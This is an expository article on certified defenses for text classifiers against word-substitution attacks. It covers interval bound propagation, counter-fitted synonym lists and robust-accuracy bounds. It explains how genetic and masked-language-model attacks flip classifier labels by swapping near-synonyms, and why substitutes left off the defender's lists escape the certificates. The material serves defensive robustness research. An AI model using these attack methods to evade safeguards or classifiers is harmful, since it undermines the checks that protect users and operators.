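# Certified Defenses with Fixed Synonym Lists and Attacks with Contextual Word Substitutes

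## What does it mean to certify a text classifier against word substitution?

A certified defense against word substitution is a way of building a text classifier so that a computer can prove that certain word changes won't alter the label it gives a text. Each proof covers one text and every version of it made by replacing some or all of the words with listed synonyms. The first such proofs for neural networks that process language appeared in 2019, after researchers had shown that attackers could change a classifier's answer by swapping a few words for near-synonyms. The defender fixes the list of synonyms in advance, but attackers don't have to use it, and some take their replacement words from a language model instead.

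### Classifiers, word vectors and masked language models

A text classifier assigns a text one label from a fixed set. In sentiment analysis, the task behind most of the experiments below, the text is often a film review and the labels are "positive" and "negative". In *Logistic Regression and Text Classification*, Jurafsky and Martin (2025) describe how such a classifier is usually trained. People label example texts by hand, and a learning algorithm adjusts the classifier's numerical weights until its outputs match those labels as closely as possible. For a new text, the classifier computes a probability for each label. In their example, a review that calls the writing second-rate but the cast great gets a 0.70 probability of being positive. The classifier labels it "positive" because this is above the threshold of 0.5.

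Neural networks compute with numbers, so they first replace each word with a word vector, a list of perhaps 300 numbers based on which words tend to appear near it. *Embeddings* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) illustrates this with counts from Wikipedia: "pie" occurs near "cherry" 442 times and near "strawberry" 60 times, but near "digital" only 5 times. Words that appear near similar words end up with similar vectors, so the distance between two vectors roughly measures how alike the words are. But the words with vectors closest to that of "sweet" include "honey", "candy", "juice" and "chocolate", none of which could replace "sweet" in a sentence. Strict synonyms can replace each other in any sentence without changing the conditions under which it is true, and Jurafsky and Martin add that probably no two words are absolutely identical in meaning. Any synonym list is therefore an approximation,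 whether it is built from word vectors or from a thesaurus.

A word vector of this kind is the same in every sentence, whereas a masked language model computes its output from the whole sentence, because it is trained to fill in blanks. The best-known one is BERT, from the paper *BERT* (2018). Training picks 15% of the words (strictly, word pieces) at random, hides most of them, and adjusts the network to give the original words a high probability based on the words on both sides (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026, *Masked Language Models*). Given a sentence with one word missing, the trained network returns a probability for each of the roughly 30,000 entries in its vocabulary, which ranks them by how well they fit that slot. Words that fit the same slot can differ in meaning, as "delicious" and "awful" do in "lunch was ___". BERT-Attack and related attacks take their substitutes from such rankings.

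### One changed word

In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) trained a convolutional network, which processes short runs of neighboring words, to classify IMDB film reviews as positive or negative. The network correctly labeled a review containing the words "I've finally found a movie worse than" as negative. When "discovered" replaced "found", the network labeled the same review positive.

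A word-substitution attack is an automated search for replacements like this one. The attacker starts from a text that the classifier gets right, tries out substitutes, and keeps those that push the classifier toward a wrong label. Some flips take many substitutions. In another review, the attack changed 15 words, including three that turned "The creature looked very cheesy" into "The creature seemed supremely dorky". Ordinary networks can be fooled even on reviews where they give the correct label a probability well above 0.5. In 92% of the cases where the attack fooled the normally trained network, the network had put more than 70% probability on the correct label beforehand.

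Besides substituting words, an attacker can misspell them or rewrite whole sentences. *A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP* (Goyal, Doddapaneni and colleagues, 2022) covers all three. A spelling checker catches many misspellings. According to *S-GBT* (Bouri, Erradi and Saoud, 2026), paraphrases often alter the meaning. Word substitution is harder to dismiss on either ground, because every word in the altered text is a real word and the text can still read naturally.

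### The perturbation set

A proof that a classifier resists attack must start from a description of what the attacker may do, which security researchers call a threat model. Working on images, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) made this the first step of their framework in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, where they specify the set of changes that the attacker can make to each input.

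For word substitution, let the text $x$ consist of the words $x_1, x_2, \dots, x_L$, and let $y$ be its correct label. For each position $i$ the defender fixes a set $S(x,i)$ of allowed words, which always includes the original word $x_i$. The perturbation set is then

$$B(x) = \{\, \tilde{x}_1 \tilde{x}_2 \dots \tilde{x}_L \;:\; \tilde{x}_i \in S(x,i) \text{ for every } i \,\},$$

that is, every sentence whose $i$-th word comes from $S(x,i)$. In the simplest case the allowed words depend only on the word they replace, so that $S(x,i)$ is just the substitution list $S(x_i)$. Jia and colleagues also drop listed words that fit the original sentence badly when they test a classifier, which is why the sentence $x$ appears in their notation. Suppose a review contains "best", "made" and "films", with "better", "delivered" and "movies" as their only substitutes, and no other word has any. Then $B(x)$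 has $2 \times 2 \times 2 = 8$ members, including the original.

Under this definition, the attacker cannot insert, delete or reorder words. Jia and colleagues also compute all the substitution lists from the original text and allow each word to change only once. The earlier attack they adapted replaced words one at a time and looked up new candidates for the already altered text, so a word could be replaced repeatedly, each time by a close neighbor, until it was far from the original word. The set of texts reachable in this way is hard to define, let alone prove anything about.

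The definition assigns the label $y$ to every text in $B(x)$. Jia and colleagues chose their lists so that an altered text would probably be grammatical and keep its label, but this is an assumption about English that the proof does not establish.

Testing a classifier on every member of $B(x)$ is usually impractical because the number of variants multiplies with each word that can be replaced. If each word has eight substitutes, and so nine options counting the original, ten words already give $9^{10}$ sentences, about 3.5 billion. The IMDB reviews in the experiments of Jia and colleagues have a median of $10^{31}$ variants and a maximum of $10^{271}$. About 33 words with eight substitutes each are enough to reach the median. A computer that classified a billion variants per second would need about 300 trillion years to test a review with the median number of variants.

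Enumeration works for short sentences if the attacker may change only a few words. *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* (Huang, Stanforth and colleagues, 2019) defines the perturbation set with such a limit. For single sentences from film reviews, the largest number of texts to check was 49 with one synonym replacement, 674 with up to two and 5,136 with up to three. For typing errors, where any letter may change into a neighbor on the keyboard, three changes gave up to 1.4 million texts.

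### Robust accuracy and its two limits

A classifier is robust at $x$ if it gives the correct label to every member of $B(x)$. Its robust accuracy is the share of test texts at which it is robust. Since $B(x)$ contains $x$, this share cannot exceed clean accuracy, the share of unaltered test texts that the classifier labels correctly.

For long texts nobody can compute robust accuracy exactly, for the reason just given, but it is possible to trap it between two numbers. The upper one comes from running an attack. If the attack finds a member of $B(x)$ with the wrong label, the classifier is certainly not robust at $x$. If it finds none, there may still be one that it missed. Accuracy under attack is therefore at least as high as robust accuracy. The lower number comes from a proof procedure that errs in the opposite direction: when it succeeds, no member of $B(x)$ has the wrong label, and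 when it fails, the classifier may be robust anyway. Certified accuracy counts only the successes. Together,

$$\text{certified accuracy} \;\le\; \text{robust accuracy} \;\le\; \text{accuracy under attack}.$$

Jia and colleagues measured both limits on 1,000 IMDB reviews. Their attack was a genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of altered reviews and repeatedly changes and recombines them. Their proofs came from interval bound propagation (IBP), which computes upper and lower limits for each value inside the network. For the convolutional network, the results under three kinds of training were as follows:

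| Training | Certified accuracy (%) | Accuracy under attack (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.1 | 7.9 |
| Data augmentation (random substitutions added to the training texts) | 0.3 | 35.2 |
| Certified training | 74.2 | 75.0 |

The gap between the columns matters as much as their height because it shows how many reviews remain undecided. With certified training, only 8 in 1,000 do. With data augmentation, the true robust accuracy could be anywhere from 0.3% to 35.2%, because a stronger attack might lower the upper number and a sharper proof might raise the lower one. Certified training reduced clean accuracy from 89% to 81%. Computing the certificates took 5 seconds for all 1,000 reviews, while the attack took more than three hours.

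Accuracy under attack can be misleading on its own. Huang and colleagues could measure by how much, because their perturbation sets were small enough to enumerate. Their character-level classifier, trained on attacked examples, kept 74.9% accuracy when an attack could make up to three typing errors per sentence. Exhaustive search over the same set of errors lowered the figure to 25.8%. For synonyms, where the sets are much smaller, the two figures were 76.8% and 74.6%. The attack was therefore nearly as good as exhaustive search for synonyms but far worse for typing errors, and this difference could not have been known without the enumeration. Even for synonyms, the attack missed some single-word substitutions that changed the prediction, including a sentence whose predicted sentiment went from positive to negative when "gives" replaced "provides".

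The upper limit also holds only if the attack stays inside $B(x)$. Not all published figures meet this condition. Bouri and colleagues report 90.7% "certified robust accuracy" for a classifier that sorts questions from Yahoo! Answers by topic. Their experiment measured accuracy under an attack, which does not give a lower limit. The figure is not a reliable upper limit either, because the attack took its substitutes from a different resource than the lists that define their perturbation set. They also counted only questions that the classifier had labeled correctly before the attack. Clean accuracy was 63.3%, so the classifier withstood the attack on about 57% of all questions, assuming the sample was representative.

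### Training against attacks and training for proofs

Most defenses share one training objective, which Mądry and colleagues put in the form of a contest. Let $\theta$ stand for the network's weights and $\ell$ for the loss, a number that is large when the network gives the correct label a low probability. With the perturbation set for word substitution, the objective is

$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\tilde{x} \in B(x)} \ell(\theta, \tilde{x}, y) \Big].$$

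The attacker solves the inner maximum by finding the member of $B(x)$ on which the network's loss is highest. The defender chooses weights that minimize this worst-case loss, averaged over the data, which is the outer minimum. If the inner maximum is small enough for a given text, no allowed substitution can make the network misclassify it.

Adversarial training and certified training differ in how they handle the inner maximum, which nobody can compute exactly for a long text. Adversarial training runs an attack and trains on whatever the attack finds. The loss on that example is at most the true maximum and may be far below it, so the network may learn to resist one search method while remaining vulnerable to worse sentences that the method misses. For images, Mądry and colleagues had some evidence that this is a minor problem. They restarted a gradient-based attack from 100,000 random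 points around each of several images, and the runs ended at nearly the same loss. This evidence is less reassuring for text, because pixel values can change by tiny amounts in the direction that raises the loss, but words can only be replaced whole. Jia and colleagues rejected adversarial training for their own experiments because a search at every training step would have been too slow. The drop from 74.9% to 25.8% in the experiments of Huang and colleagues occurred in an adversarially trained network.

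Certified training replaces the inner maximum with a provable upper bound and minimizes that bound instead. If the bound is small, the true maximum must be small too. But the bound may overestimate the maximum so much that it fails to certify a network that is in fact robust, and tightening it during training may reduce ordinary accuracy. The looseness of the bound is the main reason to train for the proof from the start. In the table above, the standard network and the one trained with data augmentation both have almost no certified reviews.

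*SoK* (2020), a survey of certified robustness across machine learning, also distinguishes empirical defenses, which new attacks can usually break, from certified defenses, which give a lower bound on robust accuracy against any attack "under certain conditions". For word substitution, the most important condition is the perturbation set.

### The form of a certificate

Written out, a certificate for the text $x$ is the statement

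$$\text{for every } \tilde{x} \in B(x): \quad f(\tilde{x}) = f(x) = y,$$

where $f$ is the classifier. It has two parts. The first equation, that the answer stays the same across the set, is the one that takes work to prove. The second, that the answer is correct, needs a known label, so researchers can check it on test data but not on a new review from a stranger. Each certificate also belongs to a single text. A certified accuracy of 74.2% means that the proof went through for 742 of 1,000 reviews, and it provides no certificate for the next review to arrive.

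Because the guarantee holds "for every" sentence in $B(x)$, it is much stronger than surviving an attack. No search, including methods not yet invented, can find a sentence in $B(x)$ that changes the classifier's label. But the defender wrote the synonym lists that define $B(x)$, and the attacker may use words that aren't on them. Bouri and colleagues observe that many certified defenses assume access to the attacker's synonym set, an assumption they call "often unrealistic in practice". Suppose an attacker uses a masked language model to generate words that fit in place of "found" and picks one that is not in $S(\text{found})$. The new sentence lies outside $B(x)$, so the certificate does not guarantee its label.

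## Where do the defenders' synonym lists come from, and what do they contain?

Several of the best-known defenses took their synonym lists from an attack. *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues, 2018) introduced a genetic algorithm that changed a film-review classifier's answer on 97% of the reviews tested. The algorithm looked up substitutes in word vectors adjusted by counter-fitting, which moves synonyms together and antonyms apart. Defenders have reused these vectors and settings ever since, so the contents of their lists depend largely on how counter-fitting works.

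### Why ordinary word vectors mix up opposites

Alzantot and colleagues started from GloVe word vectors, which place antonyms close together because antonyms occur in similar contexts. People write about expensive and inexpensive restaurants in almost the same sentences, so the two adjectives get similar vectors. *Counter-fitting Word Vectors to Linguistic Constraints* (Mrkšić et al., 2016) lists the five nearest GloVe neighbors of "expensive" as "pricey", "cheaper", "costly", "overpriced" and "inexpensive", and the nearest neighbor of "east" as "west".

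They were concerned with dialogue systems, which must not offer an expensive restaurant to someone who asked for a cheap one. The problem is just as serious for a defender. If "inexpensive" were on the substitution list for "expensive", the defender would train the classifier to ignore the difference between them.

### Counter-fitting step by step

Counter-fitting adjusts word vectors that have already been trained. It uses a set $\mathrm{Syn}$ of known synonym pairs and a set $\mathrm{Ant}$ of known antonym pairs. The original vector of word $u$ is $v_u$, and the new one is $v'_u$. The distance between two vectors is $d(a,b) = 1 - \cos(a,b)$, which is 0 when they point the same way and 1 when they are at right angles. The method minimizes the sum of three terms.

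The first term pushes antonyms apart:

$$\mathrm{AR} = \sum_{(u,w)\in \mathrm{Ant}} \max\big(0,\; 1 - d(v'_u, v'_w)\big).$$

An antonym pair adds to this sum until its vectors are at right angles, after which the term leaves it alone. The second term pulls synonyms together, and only identical directions bring it down to zero:

$$\mathrm{SA} = \sum_{(u,w)\in \mathrm{Syn}} \max\big(0,\; d(v'_u, v'_w)\big).$$

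With only these two terms, the method could wreck everything that the original vectors had captured about words in neither set. The third term therefore adds a penalty whenever two words that used to be close drift apart:

$$\mathrm{VSP} = \sum_{i} \sum_{j \in N(i)} \max\big(0,\; d(v'_i, v'_j) - d(v_i, v_j)\big),$$

where $N(i)$ contains the words within a distance of 0.2 of word $i$ in the original space. Mrkšić and colleagues gave the three terms equal weight. The whole computation, 20 passes of gradient descent, took less than two minutes on a laptop.

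After counter-fitting, the nearest neighbors of "expensive" are "costly", "pricy", "overpriced", "pricey" and "afford". The antonyms are gone, but "afford" is a verb and cannot replace an adjective. The new neighbors of "British" include "London" and "BBC". None of the three terms in the counter-fitting objective accounts for grammar or for whether one word can replace another in a sentence.

All the synonym pairs and some of the antonym pairs came from PPDB, a large database of automatically collected paraphrases. The rest of the antonym pairs came from WordNet, a dictionary-like database compiled by hand. Together, the two sources gave 31,828 synonym pairs and 12,802 antonym pairs for a vocabulary of 76,427 words. That is fewer than one synonym pair for every two words, so the original vectors must still account for many of the neighbors.

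Counter-fitting raised the correlation between GloVe's similarity rankings and human judgments from 0.41 to 0.58 on the SimLex-999 test. Mrkšić and colleagues got a higher score with Paragram, a set of vectors already trained on PPDB, which went from 0.69 to 0.74. Individual human annotators averaged 0.78.

### WordNet and word senses

WordNet's basic unit is the synonym set, or synset, a group of words that share one sense. A word with several senses belongs to several synsets. "Film" shares one synset with "movie" and "picture" and another with "plastic film", the kind used to wrap food. "Picture" also shares a synset with "painting".

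The words in a synset are roughly interchangeable in the sense they share. But a substitution list is usually indexed by word, so a program that looks up "picture" without working out which sense the sentence uses will get substitutes for every sense. "The best picture of the year" could then become "the best painting of the year". GloVe-style word vectors have a similar weakness, since each word has a single vector for all its senses.

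Counter-fitting used WordNet only for antonyms. Here too, Mrkšić and colleagues ignored word senses, treating two words as antonyms if any sense of one was opposed to any sense of the other.

### From the attack to the defenses

At each step, the attack of Alzantot and colleagues picks a word, finds its eight nearest neighbors in the counter-fitted space, and discards any at a Euclidean distance of more than 0.5. A language model then ranks the remaining candidates by how well they fit the context, and the attack keeps the best four. It replaces the original word with whichever of these most increases the probability of the wrong label.

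Alzantot and colleagues also had evidence that people weren't fooled. They showed 100 altered reviews to 20 volunteers, and 92.3% of the answers matched the original label. The volunteers also rated how similar the altered reviews were to the originals, on a scale from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very different). The average was 2.23, close to the midpoint of 2.5.

Jia and colleagues cited this evidence when they adopted the same neighbors for their certified defense, but it only partly supports their perturbation set. The attack could change at most 20% of the words in a review, and its successful attacks changed 14.7% on average. Their perturbation set has no such limit, so it includes reviews in which every word with a listed substitute has changed, and nobody in the 2018 study read reviews like these.

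Jia and colleagues changed the procedure in three ways. First, they fixed the allowed substitutions relative to the original sentence, because the attack's method of looking up candidates for the altered text gave a "hard-to-define attack surface". Changing one word could make a substitute for its neighbor available or unavailable. The attack's method was also slow, because the language model had to rescore the candidates at every step.

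The second change was a faster language model that could read more context: six words on either side instead of one. Jia and colleagues also replaced the ranking with a threshold. A neighbor $\tilde{x}_i$ of the word $x_i$ stays on the list if

$$\log P(x_{i-6},\dots,\tilde{x}_i,\dots,x_{i+6}) \;\ge\; \log P(x_{i-6},\dots,x_i,\dots,x_{i+6}) - 5.$$

With natural logarithms, this allows substitutes that make the passage up to about 150 times less probable ($e^5 \approx 148$). It filters out nonsense but doesn't guarantee good style.

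Jia and colleagues applied the filter only during testing. They trained the network against all of each word's neighbors, including those that didn't fit the sentence, to keep it from specializing in the choices of one language model. The network therefore trains against more substitutes than its certificates cover. A sentence's certificate does not cover neighbors that the filter rejects in that sentence, even though they are on the word's unfiltered list.

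### One recipe, reused

Later defenses mostly kept this construction. *Towards Robustness Against Natural Language Word Substitutions* (Dong, Ji and colleagues, 2021) reused the existing substitution set to compare its training method, ASCC, fairly with that of Jia and colleagues, and left building better sets to future work. *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* (Bouri and Saoud, 2025) used eight neighbors and a distance of 0.5 for its growth bound matrix method, which limits how much a change in a network's input can change its output. The method's 2026 successor, S-GBT, uses the same settings.

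Huang and colleagues took synonym pairs directly from PPDB and filtered them by part of speech. They used counter-fitted vectors only as the network's input. *SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020), a defense based on randomized smoothing, accepted every word with a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to the original word in a counter-fitted space. *CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) combined WordNet with embedding neighbors and specialist word lists. It used this pool to generate random variants of a text, but its certificate counts changed words and doesn't use a list.

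| Defense | Source of substitutes | Limit on similarity | Substitutes per word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jia and colleagues | Counter-fitted vectors | Euclidean distance, plus a language-model filter when testing | Up to 8 |
| Huang and colleagues | PPDB, filtered by part of speech | No distance limit given | Varies; at most 49 texts per sentence with one replacement |
| Ye and colleagues | Counter-fitted GloVe vectors, processed further | Cosine of at least 0.8 | Every word within the limit |
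| Dong and colleagues (ASCC) | Same set as Jia and colleagues | Same | Up to 8 |
| Bouri and Saoud (growth bound matrix) | "GloVe embedding space" | Euclidean distance of 0.5 | Up to 8 |
| Bouri and colleagues (S-GBT) | "GloVe embedding space" | Euclidean distance of 0.5 | Up to 8 |
| Wang and colleagues (CluCERT) | WordNet, embedding neighbors, specialist word lists | Sentence similarity, with a threshold tuned for each task | Varies |

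The settings of the 2018 attack were still in use eight years later. Even the two growth-bound papers use them, though both object to assuming that the defender knows the attacker's synonyms.

Lists built with the same settings may still differ. Both growth-bound papers call the space GloVe and don't mention counter-fitting. This is probably shorthand, since both follow Jia and colleagues, but if they did use plain GloVe, "inexpensive" would be a candidate for "expensive". The software library *TextAttack* (2020) includes a version of the 2018 attack by Alzantot and colleagues, with eight candidates and a limit of 0.5. It labels the vectors "paragramcf", which suggests counter-fitted Paragram vectors, although Alzantot and colleagues report using GloVe. It labels the limit "mse", an abbreviation that normally refers to squared distances.

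Ye and colleagues' cosine limit of 0.8 is looser than a Euclidean distance limit of 0.5. For vectors of length 1, the two measures are related by $\lVert a-b\rVert^2 = 2(1-\cos(a,b))$, so a distance of 0.5 corresponds to a cosine of 0.875. The comparison is only approximate because Ye and colleagues processed their vectors further after counter-fitting. They also don't apply the cap of eight.

### What the substitutes look like

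The altered reviews that Jia and colleagues print from their experiments give a fair idea of what the lists allow. Many substitutions are harmless, such as "greatest" for "biggest" and "theatres" for "theaters". Others use the wrong sense of the word. The attack replaced "worst" with "toughest" in a complaint about "some of the worst writing and directing", and elsewhere changed "badly written" to "desperately written" and "bad" to "wicked". Some substitutions break the grammar or logic of the sentence, as when "till" became "unless" and "did" became "am".

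The attack searches for the substitutions that damage the classifier most, so these examples are not a random sample. But all of them were on the lists and passed the language-model filter. A certificate for the first review would also have to guarantee a negative label for "the toughest writing and directing".

A part-of-speech filter removes some of these errors but not the subtler ones. In experiments by Huang and colleagues, the phrase "fails loudly in execution", describing a film, became "fails aloud in execution". Both words are adverbs with similar meanings, but "aloud" doesn't work in that sentence.

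### Why synonyms do not form groups

It seems much simpler to defend against synonyms by sorting the vocabulary into groups of synonyms and giving every word in a group the same vector. The classifier then receives the same input for every member of $B(x)$ and must give them all the same label, so there is no need to compute bounds.

This works only if synonymy is an equivalence relation, which requires it to be symmetric (if $a$ is a synonym of $b$, then $b$ is a synonym of $a$) and transitive (if $a$ is a synonym of $b$ and $b$ of $c$, then $a$ is a synonym of $c$). The relation in the lists is not transitive. When Jia and colleagues joined each word to its neighbors, those to their neighbors, and so on, 19,122 of the 50,000 words in the vocabulary fell into a single group that contained "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible".

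A chain of synonyms can drift away from the first word's meaning partly because words have several senses. "Film" leads to "picture" and "picture" to "painting", and each step is correct in some sentence. The rest of the explanation is the geometry of the word vectors. For vectors of length 1, a distance of 0.5 is an angle of about 29 degrees. Counter-fitting tries to put antonyms 90 degrees apart, so four steps of that size in the right direction are enough to get from a word to its opposite, if there are words along the way.

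The lists aren't necessarily symmetric either. If a word has few close neighbors, its nearest eight may include a word from a crowded region that has eight closer neighbors of its own, so the second word's list leaves out the first. Ye and colleagues assume symmetry, but the cap of eight can break the symmetry that a cosine limit alone would guarantee.

In Dong and colleagues' experiments, a grouped classifier had 71.3% accuracy on IMDB reviews, with or without an attack. ASCC reached 82.5% on unaltered reviews and 79.0% under the genetic attack. Clean accuracy was therefore more than 11 percentage points lower with grouping. However, the grouped classifier's 71.3% is guaranteed, whereas ASCC's 79.0% is only its accuracy under that attack. In separate experiments, Jia and colleagues certified 74.2%, only about three points more than grouping, a very crude method, achieves.

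Chains also limit what any certificate can achieve. If a positive review depends on the word "good", replacing that word step by step along a chain of neighbors until it becomes "bad" makes the review negative. A classifier that labels both the first and last versions correctly must change its answer somewhere along the chain. The two texts on either side of that change differ by one listed substitution but get different labels, so the classifier cannot be robust at both. Unless the language-model filter breaks every such chain, no useful classifier can be robust at every possible text.

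For the same reason, a certificate for $x$ is not also a certificate for the altered texts it covers. It may guarantee the label when "picture" replaces "film", but "picture" has its own synonym list. An attacker who then replaces "picture" with a word from that list can produce a text outside $B(x)$, even though the defender's lists allow each substitution.

### Words without neighbors

Outside the giant group, most words have no neighbors. Jia and colleagues counted 24,389 such words, which is 79% of the words outside the group and 49% of the whole vocabulary. They have no neighbors because of the distance limit, without which every word would have eight. For each of these words, $S(w) = \{w\}$, so the word stays the same in every text in the perturbation set.

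These are counts of dictionary entries, and common words may well have more neighbors than rare ones. Dong and colleagues put the average number of variants of an IMDB review at $6^{108}$, which would correspond to 108 replaceable words with six options each. Alzantot and colleagues report that reviews average 229 words. On these rough figures, about half the words in a typical review have no listed substitute.

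Training for certificates encourages a network to rely on words that the attacker cannot change, because doing so does not reduce its robustness. Jia and colleagues wrote that a model would be "strongly incentivized" to base its predictions on words with no counter-fitted vector, which have no possible neighbors, and that this was not a valid robustness strategy in general. They therefore deleted these words from the IMDB reviews. But they kept the 24,389 words that have a vector and no neighbors, and the same incentive applies to those. This incentive may help explain how a classifier that cannot distinguish "good" from "bad" still gets 71.3% of reviews right.

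A masked language model also generates replacements for these words, and every replacement is an out-of-list substitute, even if it is a perfect synonym.

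## How do interval bounds and list-based training use the list?

Neural networks compute with vectors, so a defender represents each substitution list as a set of points in vector space. Interval bound propagation (IBP) encloses these points in a box and tries to prove that the classifier gives the same label everywhere inside it. The box is larger than necessary but simple enough for a proof. Other defenses use a tighter region without a proof, or replace all the words on a list with a single word.

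### The box around a word

Let $\phi(w)$ be the vector of the word $w$. For each position $i$ in the text and each coordinate $j$ of the vector, Jia and colleagues take the smallest and largest values that occur among the allowed words:

$$\underline{v}_{ij} = \min_{w \in S(x,i)} \phi(w)_j, \qquad \overline{v}_{ij} = \max_{w \in S(x,i)} \phi(w)_j .$$

These limits define the smallest axis-aligned box that contains all the vectors. The box also contains many points that aren't the vector of any word. IBP treats all of them as possible inputs, so proofs are harder to get but still valid.

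Consider a classifier that adds up one number per word, subtracts 0.4, and labels a review positive if the result is above zero. Suppose "best" has the value 0.9 and its listed substitutes "finest" and "better" have the values 0.8 and 0.6, while "film" has the value 0.1 and its only substitute, "movie", has the value 0.0. The review "best film" then scores $0.9 + 0.1 - 0.4 = 0.6$. The two boxes are the intervals from 0.6 to 0.9 and from 0.0 to 0.1, so the lowest possible score is $0.6 + 0.0 - 0.4 = 0.2$. Because this is above zero, the label "positive" is certified for all six variants.

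Now the attacker replaces "best" with "first", which is not on the list and counts 0.1. "First film" scores $0.1 + 0.1 - 0.4 = -0.2$, and the label flips. The certificate is still correct because it did not cover "first".

It does cover some unlisted words. If "superb" counts 0.7, then "superb film" is safe too, because the calculation used only the ends of the interval. The proof holds for any word whose vector falls inside the box. This happens easily with one coordinate, but with 300 coordinates the vector has to lie between the limits on every one. Suppose an unlisted word's vector came from the same distribution as those of nine listed words, with independent coordinates. On each coordinate, the chance that the new word has neither the highest nor the lowest of the ten values is 8 in 10. The chance that this holds for all 300 is $0.8^{300}$, or about $10^{-29}$. Real coordinates are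 correlated, so the true chance is probably higher, but a defender can't rely on the box to cover synonyms that the list missed.

### Carrying the limits through the network

IBP then works through the network layer by layer, and each type of operation needs its own rule.

An affine layer multiplies its inputs by fixed weights $a$, adds them up and adds a constant $b$. If the inputs $z$ lie between $\underline{z}$ and $\overline{z}$, the output lies between $\mu - r$ and $\mu + r$, where

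$$\mu = \tfrac{1}{2}\, a^{\top}(\underline{z} + \overline{z}) + b, \qquad r = \tfrac{1}{2}\, |a|^{\top}(\overline{z} - \underline{z}).$$

In the example, $\mu = 0.75 + 0.05 - 0.4 = 0.4$ and $r = 0.15 + 0.05 = 0.2$, which gives the interval from 0.2 to 0.6.

Between affine layers, networks apply activation functions such as ReLU, which turns negative values into zero. These functions never decrease as their input grows, so IBP applies them to both limits. Earlier work on images established these two rules, which are enough for a convolutional network.

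Jia and colleagues added rules for two operations that are common in language networks. Long short-term memory networks (LSTMs) read a text word by word and multiply values together to control how much they keep in memory. The extremes of a product $z_1 z_2$ always occur where both factors are at one of their limits, so the rule is to compute four products and take the smallest and largest:

$$\underline{z}_1\underline{z}_2, \quad \underline{z}_1\overline{z}_2, \quad \overline{z}_1\underline{z}_2, \quad \overline{z}_1\overline{z}_2 .$$

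If one factor lies between −1 and 2 and the other between 3 and 4, the products of the endpoints are −3, −4, 6 and 8, so the result lies between −4 and 8.

The other operation is softmax, which converts a set of scores into positive weights that add up to 1. Attention layers use these weights to determine how much each word contributes to the representation of another. A word's weight is largest when its own score is as high as possible and all the others are as low as possible:

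$$\overline{z}^{\,\text{out}}_c = \frac{\exp(\overline{z}_c)}{\exp(\overline{z}_c) + \sum_{j \neq c} \exp(\underline{z}_j)} .$$

Swapping the upper and lower limits gives the smallest weight.

Each rule is exact for a single output whose inputs vary independently. The limits become loose when IBP chains the rules, because it does not track how the values depend on one another. If $x$ lies between 0 and 1, then $x - x$ is always 0, but the interval rule gives a range from −1 to 1. Similarly, two attention weights can't both be 0.9, but IBP may give each an upper limit of 0.9.

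These errors build up along the computation, and an LSTM performs at least one step per word. Jia and colleagues certified only 63.0% of IMDB reviews with an LSTM, compared with 68.9% for a network that averages the word vectors and 74.2% for the convolutional network. They also trained an LSTM on an artificial task in which it had to decide whether the first and last words of a sequence matched when each word in between could be replaced with any other. It reached 100% certified accuracy, so IBP can handle some long-range memory, but these sequences had at most ten words.

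### Training for narrow limits

Jia and colleagues made these limits part of the training objective. If $\ell$ is the ordinary loss on a text and $\bar{\ell}$ is the upper limit that IBP computes for the loss over the whole box, training minimizes

$$\sum_{(x,y)} (1-\kappa)\, \ell(\theta, x, y) + \kappa\, \bar{\ell}(\theta, x, y).$$

The number $\kappa$ sets the balance between ordinary accuracy and provable robustness. For film reviews, it rose to 0.8 during training. One pass through the training data took two to four times as long as in ordinary training.

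Training works badly when the boxes start at full size, so Jia and colleagues started each box at the vector of the original word and grew it to full size over many passes. Without this gradual growth, certified accuracy on their development reviews fell from 72.5% to 67.6% for the convolutional network and from 68.8% to 46.6% for the averaging network.

They also changed the word vectors. Suppose two synonyms have the vectors $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$. The smallest box around them is a full square, including the corners $(0,1)$ and $(1,0)$, which are far from both words. After a rotation of 45 degrees, the two vectors differ in only one coordinate, and the box shrinks to the line between them. Jia and colleagues let the network learn a transformation of this kind by passing each pretrained vector $\phi^{\text{pre}}(w)$ through an extra layer:

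$$\phi(w) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(g(\phi^{\text{pre}}(w))\big),$$

where $g$ is a learned linear map. The order of operations is crucial. IBP has to draw the box after this layer, because a box drawn earlier already contains the unwanted corners. With the earlier box, or with no extra layer, certified accuracy on the development reviews never exceeded 52.2%. Certified training made the boxes smaller than the original ones for 78.2% of the words that have neighbors, compared with 54.5% after normal training.

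### What the first certificates achieved

In 2019 Jia and colleagues also certified classifiers for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. When the attacker could change only the second sentence, the best network had 72.7% certified accuracy and 75.0% accuracy under attack.

Certified training lowered the convolutional network's clean accuracy on IMDB from 89% to 81%. Overfitting did not cause the drop, since the certified network labeled only 86% of its training reviews correctly, less than the ordinary network's 89% on reviews it hadn't been trained on. Making the network deeper or wider didn't help, but Jia and colleagues suggested that better optimization or tighter bounds might.

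These results also depend on the language-model filter. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *Defense against Adversarial Attacks in NLP via Dirichlet Neighborhood Ensemble*, report that the filter removes about 65% of the candidates on average. Their IBP-trained convolutional network had 75.0% accuracy under the genetic attack with the filter and 70.9% without it. Accuracy without the filter could fall below the 74.2% that Jia and colleagues certified because their certificates covered only the filtered lists.

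### Pulling synonyms together

The rule for affine layers implies that narrower inputs always give narrower outputs. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Robustness-Aware Word Embedding Improves Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, applied this directly to the word vectors. Their method, EIBC, trains the vectors with a loss that shrinks the box around each word:

$$L(w) = \Big\| \max_{w' \in S(w)} |\phi(w) - \phi(w')| \Big\|_1 - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{n} \min\big(\|\phi(w) - \phi(n)\|_1,\, \alpha\big) + \alpha .$$

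The first term adds up, over all coordinates, the largest difference between the word and any listed synonym. Minimizing this term alone could pull the whole vocabulary together, since chains of synonyms connect many words. The second term therefore pushes the word away from $M$ randomly chosen non-synonyms $n$ until they are $\alpha$ apart, which Wang and colleagues set to 10.

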